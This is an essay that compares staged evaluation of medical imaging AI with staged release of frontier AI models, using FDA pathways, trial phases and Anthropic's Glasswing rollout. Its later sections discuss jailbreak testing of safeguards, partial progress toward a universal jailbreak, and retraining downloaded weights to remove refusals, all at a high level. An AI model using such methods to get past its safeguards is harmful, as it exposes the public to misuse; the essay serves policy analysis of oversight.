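# Clinical trials of medical imaging AI as a template for the staged release of frontier models

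## How imaging AI is approved and how frontier models are released

Imaging AI is software that reads medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and gives a clinician a finding, a score or a warning. In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell such software as a medical device. Evidence about a product can build up in steps, from tests on stored scans, through experiments with clinicians and live trials, to monitoring after sale.

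A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. The United States has no licensing system for these models. The developer decides who gets a new one and when, and sometimes chooses a staged release, giving the model to successively larger or less vetted groups of users instead of to everyone at once. Since 2023, several scientists and at least one White House adviser have proposed putting frontier models through something like the medical approval process. The slogan "an FDA for AI" leaves out details of both systems that determine how far this could work.

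### Scoring a mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a screening exam usually consists of four, two of each side. An AI program might read the four images and return a score from 1 to 100 that rises with the likelihood that the woman has cancer. Its developers train it on stored exams for which biopsies or later check-ups have shown whether the woman had cancer. Someone has to choose a threshold above which the program flags an exam for a closer look. Every exam then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was flagged and whether the woman has cancer. The invented counts below are for 10,000 women at a routine screening.

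| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the program flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag, here 8,955 out of 9,950, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has cancer, here 0.5%.

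Even with a specificity of 90%, only about one flagged woman in 26 has cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with the disease. If the same program were used in a clinic for women who had already found a lump, and 10% of them had cancer, it would flag 800 women with cancer and 900 without of every 10,000 women tested, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Nearly half the alarms would then be right. A test result therefore means little unless we know who was tested.

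Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) compares choosing the threshold to finding a drug's dose. The choice takes medical judgement about which mistake does more damage. Researchers also like to summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen exam with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without.

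The small number in the top left box makes the estimate of sensitivity imprecise. Although the study includes ten thousand women, the estimate rests on only 50 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for 40 out of 50 runs from about 67% to 89%.

### Drug phases and device routes

Drug trials come in four phases. In Phase I, researchers give a new drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to find toxic effects and a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they look for early signs that the drug works in patients, and for side effects. In Phase III, they test it in large numbers of patients against standard treatment or a placebo. Phase IV covers studies and surveillance once the drug is on sale.

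The regulator's decision falls between Phases III and IV. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many other rules require tests or disclosure without giving the regulator a veto. Carpenter and Ezell argue that combining required tests with a veto gives the FDA its power over firms. Because a firm needs particular results to get past the veto, the agency can dictate how the firm obtains them. And because a drug company earns most from its newest products, it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. They attribute most of the cost to the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

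Medical devices follow no such fixed ladder. The FDA sorts them by risk, and Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, report that it has put most radiology AI in Class II, the moderate-risk class. Three routes lead to the US market:

- 510(k) clearance, for a device that its maker can show to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.
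- De Novo classification, for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The FDA sets "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type of device, and the newcomer can then serve as a predicate for others.
- Premarket approval, the most demanding route, for high-risk Class III devices.

Hillis and colleagues trace one family of products through the De Novo and 510(k) pathways. In February 2018, Viz.ai received a De Novo authorisation for software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain and alerts a specialist to a possible stroke. By July 2022, another 30 devices had received 510(k) clearance under the same product code. Some product codes set a minimum level of performance, such as an AUC above 0.95 for one code covering software that moves urgent scans up the reading list, but many set no minimum.

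The 510(k) route is quick, but it has critics. Each device needs to resemble only its predicate, so the task that devices perform can drift over several generations. A maker may even cite a predicate that was later recalled, and devices with such predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. Makers also have an incentive to leave out a useful new feature because it would break the resemblance.

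Anyone who holds up imaging AI as a model of strict proof before release should know how modest the usual proof is. According to Hillis and colleagues, both American and European authorisations rest mostly on how the software performs on retrospective data, meaning scans that hospitals had already collected. That is a long way from a Phase III trial. (The vocabulary is moving as well: under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" on its pages where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The products are the same.)

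The FDA's device system is organised around intended use, which is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the agency authorises a device. The maker writes the intended use statement, which determines which predicates are available, which special controls apply and what the tests have to measure. The mammogram program could have several such statements. If it only sorts the day's exams so that a radiologist reads the suspicious ones first, missing a cancer causes some delay, since a human will still look at every image. If it dismisses low-scoring exams that no human then reads, the ten women in the bottom left box of the table are wrongly given the all-clear. The second use needs much stronger evidence, even if the code is identical.

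FDA clearance can cover far fewer findings than the software is able to detect. When Hillis and colleagues wrote, the European version of Annalise.ai's chest X-ray algorithm covered 124 findings, and the FDA had cleared the same algorithm for five. Lunit's covered 10 in Europe and two in the United States, and Qure.ai's covered 15 and one. The European version of Lunit's product marks the suspicious region on the image, while the American version only flags which scans are positive.

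A device's statement of intended use restricts the seller more than the buyer. An American doctor may lawfully use the device on a patient the statement doesn't cover, as doctors do with drugs. Still, the statement gives testers a specific claim to test. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, points out that a drug regulator can ask whether a drug works against an agreed end point, whereas makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to check.

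### What a frontier model is and how people get it

Carpenter and Ezell describe frontier systems as general-purpose, expensive to develop, capable of serving both useful and harmful ends, and potentially a source of systemic risks. Their generality is the clearest contrast with the mammogram program. One model may draft a contract, debug software and explain a virology paper for a user its developer has never met.

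People reach such a model in three main ways. Most use an app or website, where the developer runs the model on its own computers and controls the interface. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers, while the model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls. In both cases the developer can keep logs, block certain kinds of request, suspend an account, or replace the model overnight.

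The third way is to download the weights, the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer again. They can also train it further, which may add a skill or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer's last chance to control downloadable weights is before publication, because it cannot recall them afterwards. When the maker of a hospital device announces a recall, it has a list of customers, and those customers have legal and professional reasons to comply. A developer can take down the download page and change the licence, but existing copies still work, and it has no list of who holds them or of the modified versions they have made.

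Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased model could be stolen, whereas there is little danger of someone seizing and using an unapproved drug. They therefore ask whether approval should begin before deployment, perhaps with the training run itself, although requiring approval that early would be unusual in drug development.

### The comparison since 2019

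OpenAI tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2, a model that generates text. In February 2019 the company announced that it would hold back the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by type of user. Anyone could download each version on the day it came out, and no release could be reversed. The schedule gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

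OpenAI named the considerations that would guide each step, but did not specify any measured result that would stop the next one. The steps were therefore pauses more than gates, which are decision points with criteria that a product must meet before the next stage begins. The delay could also work only until someone else built a similar model. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size model they had trained themselves.

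OpenAI had not needed a regulator's permission for any of this. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment" (Fox News, *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*). He wanted the review done by an agency that could also monitor systems in use and recall faulty ones. He gave more detail the following month in written answers to senators (Marcus, 2023, *Replies to Senate Queries*). A small deployment for research would need little beyond registration. Before a large one, the company would have to present a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. He suggested "something analogous to clinical trials for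 new medicines". Of the well-known versions of the proposal, this one most resembles the phases of a clinical trial, because the burden of proof grows with the number of people exposed.

The White House took up the idea three years later over concerns about computer security. Anthropic, an AI developer, had disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software, and had limited access to a handful of partner companies. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an order requiring future models that might create such vulnerabilities to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network reported the remark in *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026).

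The administration soon retreated from the proposal. A draft order that leaked later that month made participation voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Görgen objected that the draft had little in common with the FDA anyway (*Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the draft assigned testing to the National Security Agency, which would have done it in secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, kept review voluntary (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI," saying that such an agency would slow American companies down (quoted in PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says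 Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, revived the proposal for FDA-style approval of AI on a podcast on 6 October 2026. He argued that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, with work that costs on the order of a billion dollars, and that AI should face a requirement at least as demanding, the Chinese portal 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). The proposal attracted him because it would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to make its case to an independent assessor before releasing a model. At present, a company releases a model and everyone else finds out about the problems.

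Marcus, Hassett and Hinton were all thinking of drugs, but imaging AI is more like frontier models. It is software that its makers revise, and, as Park and colleagues stress, its effects depend on what the person reading the output understands and does next, which is not true of a pill in the same way. It is also a less demanding precedent, since most imaging AI products never went through anything like Hinton's billion-dollar test.

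Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate has relied largely on "vague metaphors", so they list the conditions on which approval regulation depends. The regulator can identify the product and the firm behind it. Experts know most of what might go wrong. Drugs often harm the liver, for example, and there are established ways to measure and predict that harm. Outsiders can see that a test has taken place, and it is hard to develop or sell the product without the regulator noticing. Doctors and insurers help enforce the rules. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets all of these conditions today, though they accept that policy or changes in the industry could create some of the missing ones.

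The same approach works for each component of the imaging system, from reader studies (experiments in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without an AI tool) to the reports that hospitals file when something goes wrong. For each one, we can ask what it needs in order to work and whether frontier models provide it.

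## What each phase of imaging AI evaluation must show

Suppose a company has trained software to flag chest X-rays ordered by family doctors that might show lung cancer. Flagged X-rays go to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every image, so the intended use is only to change the order. The tool and its results are invented, but the assumed rate of lung cancer, six in every thousand of these patients, is what *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found at five English hospital trusts.

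In principle, an imaging AI tool reaches routine use in six steps: tests on stored images, tests on images from other hospitals, shadow deployment (running the tool on live cases while nobody acts on its output), a small supervised pilot, a comparative trial, and monitoring for as long as hospitals use the tool. The early steps are inexpensive and endanger nobody, but only the later ones can show whether patients are better off.

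### Competing sets of phases

Researchers have divided this route in several ways. Park and colleagues kept the numbering of drug trials and added a Phase 0 for building the algorithm. Jacqueline You and colleagues also used the four drug phases in a framework published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 (described in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, Anbil and Khot, 2026). *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (Shah, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2025) is written for radiology departments that want to adopt a tool. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) sets out IDEAL-AI, the newest of the four frameworks, which adapts a scheme for evaluating new surgical techniques.

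| Step | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | IDEAL-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Phases 0 and 1 | Phase 1 | Validation | Idea, Development |
| Shadow deployment | No separate phase | Phases 1 and 2 | No separate phase | Development |
| Supervised pilot | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Limited deployment | Exploration |
| Comparison with usual care | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Value assessment | Assessment |
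| Monitoring | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Surveillance | Long-term study |

Phase labels mean different things in different frameworks. For Park and colleagues, a Phase 2 study gives the tool to its intended users. In the framework that Anbil and Khot describe, a Phase 2 tool mostly runs in the background on live data, and few staff see its output. We therefore learn very little from a company's announcement that it has "passed Phase 2" unless we know which framework it is using.

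Researchers also disagree about how large each study should be. Saini and colleagues refuse to tie a stage to a number of patients, because developers may have trained an algorithm on millions of stored records without ever trying it in a clinic. They would base each study's size on the intended use, how common the disease is, the precision required, and the variety of hospitals and scanners. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, prefer fixed minimums of 500 patients in studies around the time of clearance and 2,000 in outcome trials afterwards. A fixed minimum is easier to enforce, but Saini and colleagues' approach is better because the same number of patients can include very different numbers of cases. 2,000 of the lung tool's patients would include only about 12 with cancer, while 2,000 people with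 painful wrists might include several hundred fractures.

They also want developers to write down, before tuning the model, the thresholds for continuing or stopping. Otherwise a team that hoped for 90% and got 87% can decide afterward that 85% was enough.

### Stored images, at home and elsewhere

The company first tests the tool on 2,000 X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data. The developers have not used these images to train or tune the model. The company deliberately includes 400 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, because an ordinary sample of that size would contain about a dozen. To pass the gate, the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. It flags 376 of the 400 cancers (94%, with a confidence interval from about 91% to 96%) and correctly does not flag 1,360 of the other 1,600 X-rays (85%), so it passes.

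This test shows whether the software can tell these images apart. It can't show how the software would do on images unlike these. The company found its 400 cancers by looking for X-rays on which a radiologist had reported something suspicious, so the test also leaves out any cancer that the radiologist overlooked or that didn't show up on the X-ray.

External validation repeats the test at hospitals that had no part in the training. The company sends the same frozen version to three of them, each with 200 cancers, and requires a sensitivity of at least 85% at every one. The tool finds 186, 182 and 156 of the cancers. The pooled sensitivity is 87%, which would have looked like a pass, but the company stops the project because sensitivity at the third hospital is only 78%. The engineers discover that this hospital takes many of its X-rays at the bedside with portable machines, so they add more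 images of that kind and retrain. They can't retest at the third hospital, because its images have already shaped the new version. At a new hospital, the retrained tool finds 184 of 200 cancers (92%), with a specificity of 82%.

Good results from several hospitals may not hold at the next one. *Deploying radiology AI that works helps and endures*, HealthManagement.org's summary of the Shah framework, attributes this to differences in scanners, protocols, patient mix and even reporting habits. Shah and colleagues therefore have each hospital start by testing the AI on its own data.

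### Running the tool where nobody can see it

In shadow deployment, the tool receives X-rays as they arrive. The company's tool does this for 10,000 consecutive patients at two hospitals. To pass, it must flag no more than 20% of the X-rays, because the radiologists can't treat more than that as urgent, and it must catch at least 90% of the cancers that radiologists pick up in their reports. It flags 1,840 X-rays, or 18.4%. A year later, the cancer registry shows that 60 of the patients had lung cancer. Radiologists had picked up 50 of those cases, and the tool had flagged 46 of the 50, or 92%. It had flagged only three of the other ten.

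The tool passes, but its sensitivity for all lung cancers is 49 out of 60, or 82%, well below the 92% from the last stored-image test. Sensitivity is lower because the live patients included the cancers that the stored tests had left out, not because anything went wrong with the software. Only one in 38 flagged patients has cancer.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back images from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90. The team then ran a shadow deployment between August and December 2020, testing the model on new patients while hiding its predictions from the clinicians. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

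The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side. Adjusting for both made almost no difference. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached about 0.91 in a second silent trial. Further testing on the original archive would not have exposed this problem, because every image in it was a JPEG.

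Shadow deployment also lets a hospital see how much work a software setting would create before staff have to do it. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran Annalise.ai's software in shadow mode on 13,802 consecutive X-rays in Greater Manchester. The hospitals had to choose which of the software's 124 findings should give an X-ray priority.

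| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays flagged | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% |

Clinicians reviewed the figures and chose 32. Going up to 41 would have flagged another 2,247 X-rays to catch about two more cancers. The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks, because two months was too short to learn who had cancer. Bramley and colleagues instead took sensitivity from a separate archive of 1,282 confirmed cases, all with abnormalities that the original reports had mentioned, and assumed that 1% of the live patients had a visible cancer.

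Nobody sees the AI's output during shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, so this phase can't show what people will do with it. Keeping the output hidden also makes the phase very safe, and there seems to be no good reason to skip it. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, wants them to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

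### Letting a few people use it

The pilot is the first phase in which the tool can affect patients. One hospital switches it on for 2,000 X-rays, of which it flags about 370, and a senior radiologist checks each week whether the new reading order has harmed any patients. Radiologists report the flagged X-rays in a median of 5 hours, down from 40. The wait for everyone else grows from 40 hours to 46. The hospital has agreed to stop the pilot if any patient with cancer waits more than a week for a report because the tool didn't flag their X-ray, but this doesn't happen.

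Saini and colleagues also propose that the hospital record how often clinicians override the tool and interview the people using it, since a pilot is mostly a way to find out how the software fits into a working day. An eye-screening system that had matched specialists on stored images failed in Thailand because of problems that testing on stored images could not reveal. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that poor lighting and slow internet connections led the system to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

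The pilot's patients have only about 12 cancers among them, so it provides almost no evidence about accuracy. It also can't show whether radiologists have started to skim the unflagged X-rays. Reader studies can look for that kind of effect under controlled conditions, with many more cancers per hour of a radiologist's time.

### Comparing it with ordinary care

We now know that the tool finds most visible cancers and that radiologists read the flagged images sooner. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues, tested whether patients also get their diagnosis sooner. It used Qure.ai's qXR, a product already on sale.

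In earlier work, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 63 days. To have a 95% chance of detecting a cut of 10 days, the trial needed 265 cancers in each group. At six cancers per thousand X-rays, finding 530 cancers would require about 88,000 X-rays, and the team planned for 100,000. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the five trusts ran the software on every eligible X-ray, but it moved suspicious ones up the list only on randomly chosen days. Qure.ai did not change the software during the trial.

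Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34 across the 93,326 X-rays the team analysed. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. Patients with cancer waited a median of 44 days for their diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in an announcement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. He meant telling the patient and finding a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a place on a specialist meeting's agenda.

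LungIMPACT tested only the reordering, and did so convincingly. It could not show whether having the AI is better than not having it, because radiologists could see the AI's markings on every day of the trial. An earlier study by members of the same team had shown that faster reporting can matter when the steps after it are also fast. Immediate reporting, with patients sent straight to a same-day CT scan, cut the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

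In response, the imagined company runs another trial of the same size, at hospitals that hold CT slots open for anyone with a suspicious X-ray, whether or not the tool is reordering the list that day. Patients with cancer get their diagnosis after a median of 40 days with the tool and 52 without, so the tool meets the 10-day target the company set beforehand. A trial like this can still miss a very rare fault, or one that occurs only with a scanner that none of the participating hospitals owns.

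### Keeping watch

A year later, 40 hospitals use the tool on a million X-rays annually, 6,000 of them from patients with lung cancer. Each hospital tracks the share of X-rays that the tool flags and has agreed to switch off prioritisation if that share falls below 14% or rises above 23%. At one hospital, the share jumps to 31% in the week after a new X-ray machine arrives, so the hospital returns to the old reading order until engineers find the cause.

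Numbers like these can reveal problems that trials were too small to detect. They are poor evidence of benefit, because every patient now gets the tool and there is no comparison group. Missed cancers are also discovered months late, so hospitals watch for drift in measures they can see sooner, such as the flagging rate. Under IDEAL-AI, developers take each major update back to an earlier stage.

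### The ladder from image quality to health

The phases order studies mainly by how close the tool has come to patients, whereas an older scheme, which Fryback and Thornbury published for medical imaging in 1991, orders the claims that a study can support. Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024) adapted that scheme to AI in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* and added a level for the individual hospital. The right-hand column applies RADAR's seven levels to the lung tool.

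| Level | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | The software processes X-rays reliably. |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | It flags most cancers and few healthy patients. |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists reach the right conclusion sooner or with less doubt. |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Patients get different or earlier treatment. |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Patients live longer or in better health. |
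| 6. Cost-effectiveness | The gain in health justifies what society pays for it. |
| 7. Local efficacy | The benefits hold at this hospital, with its own staff, equipment and budget. |

Success at each level depends on the levels below it but isn't guaranteed by them. LungIMPACT found faster reports, a gain at about the third level, but no gain at the fourth, because treatment started no earlier. Even the imagined company's successful trial doesn't reach the fifth level. Earlier diagnosis probably helps people with lung cancer, but the trial didn't measure whether they lived longer.

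A large, late-phase study can therefore rank low on the ladder. For example, a randomised trial with 100,000 patients that measures only sensitivity reaches just the second level.

### How often companies do any of this

Very few products have public evidence from the later phases. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, for trials linked to any of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found one for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results. Only three, or 0.2% of all the devices, had a trial whose main endpoint matters directly to a patient, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function, while 28 of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another proxy for health. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

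The counts are rough. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective. They also left out trials that companies had registered elsewhere or not at all, so LungIMPACT, which is in a different registry, wouldn't have qualified. Still, other researchers have found much the same. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, six of which reported a randomised trial. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of devices reported no clinical testing and relied on their resemblance to an earlier product.

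Of the 691 devices, 668 were cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If technical comparisons and stored images are enough to show this, the company has no regulatory reason to pay for a trial. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, and so may its own predicate, in which case no company in the chain ever had to show that patients benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that the company may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends.

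The FDA has defended even this modest gate. In October 2025, Rubrum Advising petitioned the agency to let companies that already held a clearance for certain kinds of radiology AI skip the review of later products of the same kind, under some conditions. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reported that the petition called the American process burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency as adding that one clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient even in the processes behind that device, let alone those that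 future devices would need.

Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that many of these products don't need a trial with deaths as its endpoint. If software measures the angle of a joint and the surgeon can check the measurement on the screen, a good test on stored images may be enough. Boverhof and colleagues, who want more randomised trials, accept that running one for every radiology tool would take too much time and money. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a paper on AI for gallbladder surgery, sensibly proposes that the evidence should get stronger as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible act.

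Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't sort the devices by risk, so it is unclear how many this reply covers. It is also a better reason to skip testing for harm than to skip testing for benefit. The reordering in LungIMPACT was about as low-risk as medical AI gets, since a human read every X-ray, but it took a randomised trial to discover that it didn't speed up diagnosis. A hospital that had bought the feature because it was accurate would have paid for it without getting faster diagnoses.

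Anyone who wants frontier models to be evaluated like medical AI therefore has to say whether they mean the ideal or actual practice. Copying the ideal would commit a developer to setting pass marks in advance, running the model without showing users its outputs, widening access in steps, comparing results with and without the model, and stopping when a result falls short. Copying actual device practice would let a developer release a model after showing, in tests on stored data, that it was much like the last one. That would cost less, but it would be weakest where frontier models are hardest to judge, because many small changes can add up to a model with abilities that nobody assessed at the start. Marcus and Hinton were plainly asking for something closer to the ideal. Imaging AI offers detailed plans for it, but so few companies have followed them in full that we can't tell from the field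 what it would cost to make a whole industry do so.

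## Staged access to frontier models and who can stop it

Between April and June 2026, Anthropic released one line of models in steps that somewhat resemble the phases of an imaging trial. About 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview first. Eight weeks later, Anthropic invited about 150 more, and a week after that it released a restricted version of the model's successor to the public. For each step we can ask who had access, what evidence Anthropic published, and whether it had set a pass mark beforehand.

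### From fifty organisations to everyone

Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, so Anthropic wanted the people who could repair those flaws to have the model before attackers did. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, naming eleven outside members, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The public had no access to the model, but Anthropic published its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that Mythos was a general-purpose model much like the company's existing ones, except for its skill at security research, which was Anthropic's only reason for holding it back.

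On 2 June the company invited about 150 new organisations to join the group if they met its conditions. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the existing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with older tools.

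General release followed on 9 June, when Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. Anyone could use the first, Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The second product, Claude Mythos 5, has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only the Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic also planned a version for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

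So one model had three sets of permitted uses, much as Annalise.ai's chest X-ray algorithm had different permitted uses in Europe and the United States. Anthropic's limits on use restrict the user more than a medical device's intended use does, because the classifiers screen every request to Fable.

Paying subscribers had further stages of access. They had Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it separately until the company had enough computing capacity. This schedule had nothing to do with safety. Companies stage releases for several reasons at once, so an outsider who sees a limited rollout can't assume that anyone is waiting for a test result.

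### What counted as passing

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Stating this condition in advance was more than OpenAI did with GPT-2, but as Anthropic restated the condition in June, it included no number or named test. Anyone who knew the 85% pass mark could see that the imagined lung cancer tool had failed when it scored 78% at the third hospital, whereas only Anthropic could say whether its safeguards were strong enough.

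It gave several pieces of evidence that they were:

- It ran a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding weaknesses. They tested for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request.
- It hired outside organisations to attack the safeguards on long tasks. None had found a universal jailbreak so far, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short first attempt.
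- An unnamed partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known tricks. Fable complied with none.
- The classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, in tests where nobody tried to evade them.
- The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The 1,000 hours amount to about six months of full-time work for one person. A model with millions of users may face more hours of attempts than that in a day. The British result deserves more weight, because a skilled team got part of the way quickly. Nobody had said in advance whether partial progress would count as a failure, so Anthropic could mention the result and release the model the same day.

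Anthropic replied, reasonably, that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It now keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days for the same purpose. But this is a different standard from reliably preventing misuse, and it needs its own numbers for how many hours of work a jailbreak should take and how soon the company should notice it.

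The 5% figure is the easiest to misread. Anthropic presented it as a measure of inconvenience to honest users, and it is useful for that, but it doesn't measure the classifiers' sensitivity. Similarly, the share of X-rays that the lung tool flagged gave the hospitals information about workload but almost none about missed cancers. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is a real attempt at misuse. Classifiers that trigger in 5% of sessions would interrupt 500 of the 10,000, and at least 499 of those would be harmless. The rate would be practically the same whether or not the classifiers caught the dangerous session.

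Anthropic later suspended both models for a time, so general release was not the final stage. It has since reorganised Glasswing into three tiers. Security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

OpenAI had opened a broader route in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for security work that the safeguards might otherwise block, and companies could apply for whole teams. In principle this reaches many more defenders than a list of invited organisations, including people who work alone to maintain small but widely used software. Identity checks also make misuse easier to trace, but they are a weaker test than choosing partners because someone who passes can still have bad intentions.

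### Release steps beside trial phases

| Release step | Closest phase for imaging AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and use inside the company | Stored images, then shadow deployment | Staff act on the output, and the model may act by itself |
| Glasswing, about 50 organisations | Supervised pilot | Anthropic picked users for trustworthiness and defensive value |
| Glasswing, about 150 more | Larger pilot | Still no group without the model |
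| No equivalent step | Comparison with usual care | Nobody compared similar users with and without the model |
| Fable 5 for everyone | Monitoring after sale | The public got safeguards that Glasswing had not tested |

A hospital pilot is useful partly because its patients resemble the patients who come later. Glasswing's users were chosen by Anthropic precisely because they did not resemble the people it was worried about. More of them would not have helped, and a simple calculation shows why. The harm we should expect from deliberate misuse is roughly

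number of users × share who attempt misuse × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × damage per successful attempt.

A year of clean records from Glasswing would look the same whether the safeguards failed 1% of the time or 50%, because almost none of its carefully vetted partners would attempt misuse. The difference would matter in a release to ten million users. If one in 10,000 of them attempted something dangerous, there would be 1,000 attempts, of which ten would succeed at a 1% failure rate and 500 at a 50% failure rate.

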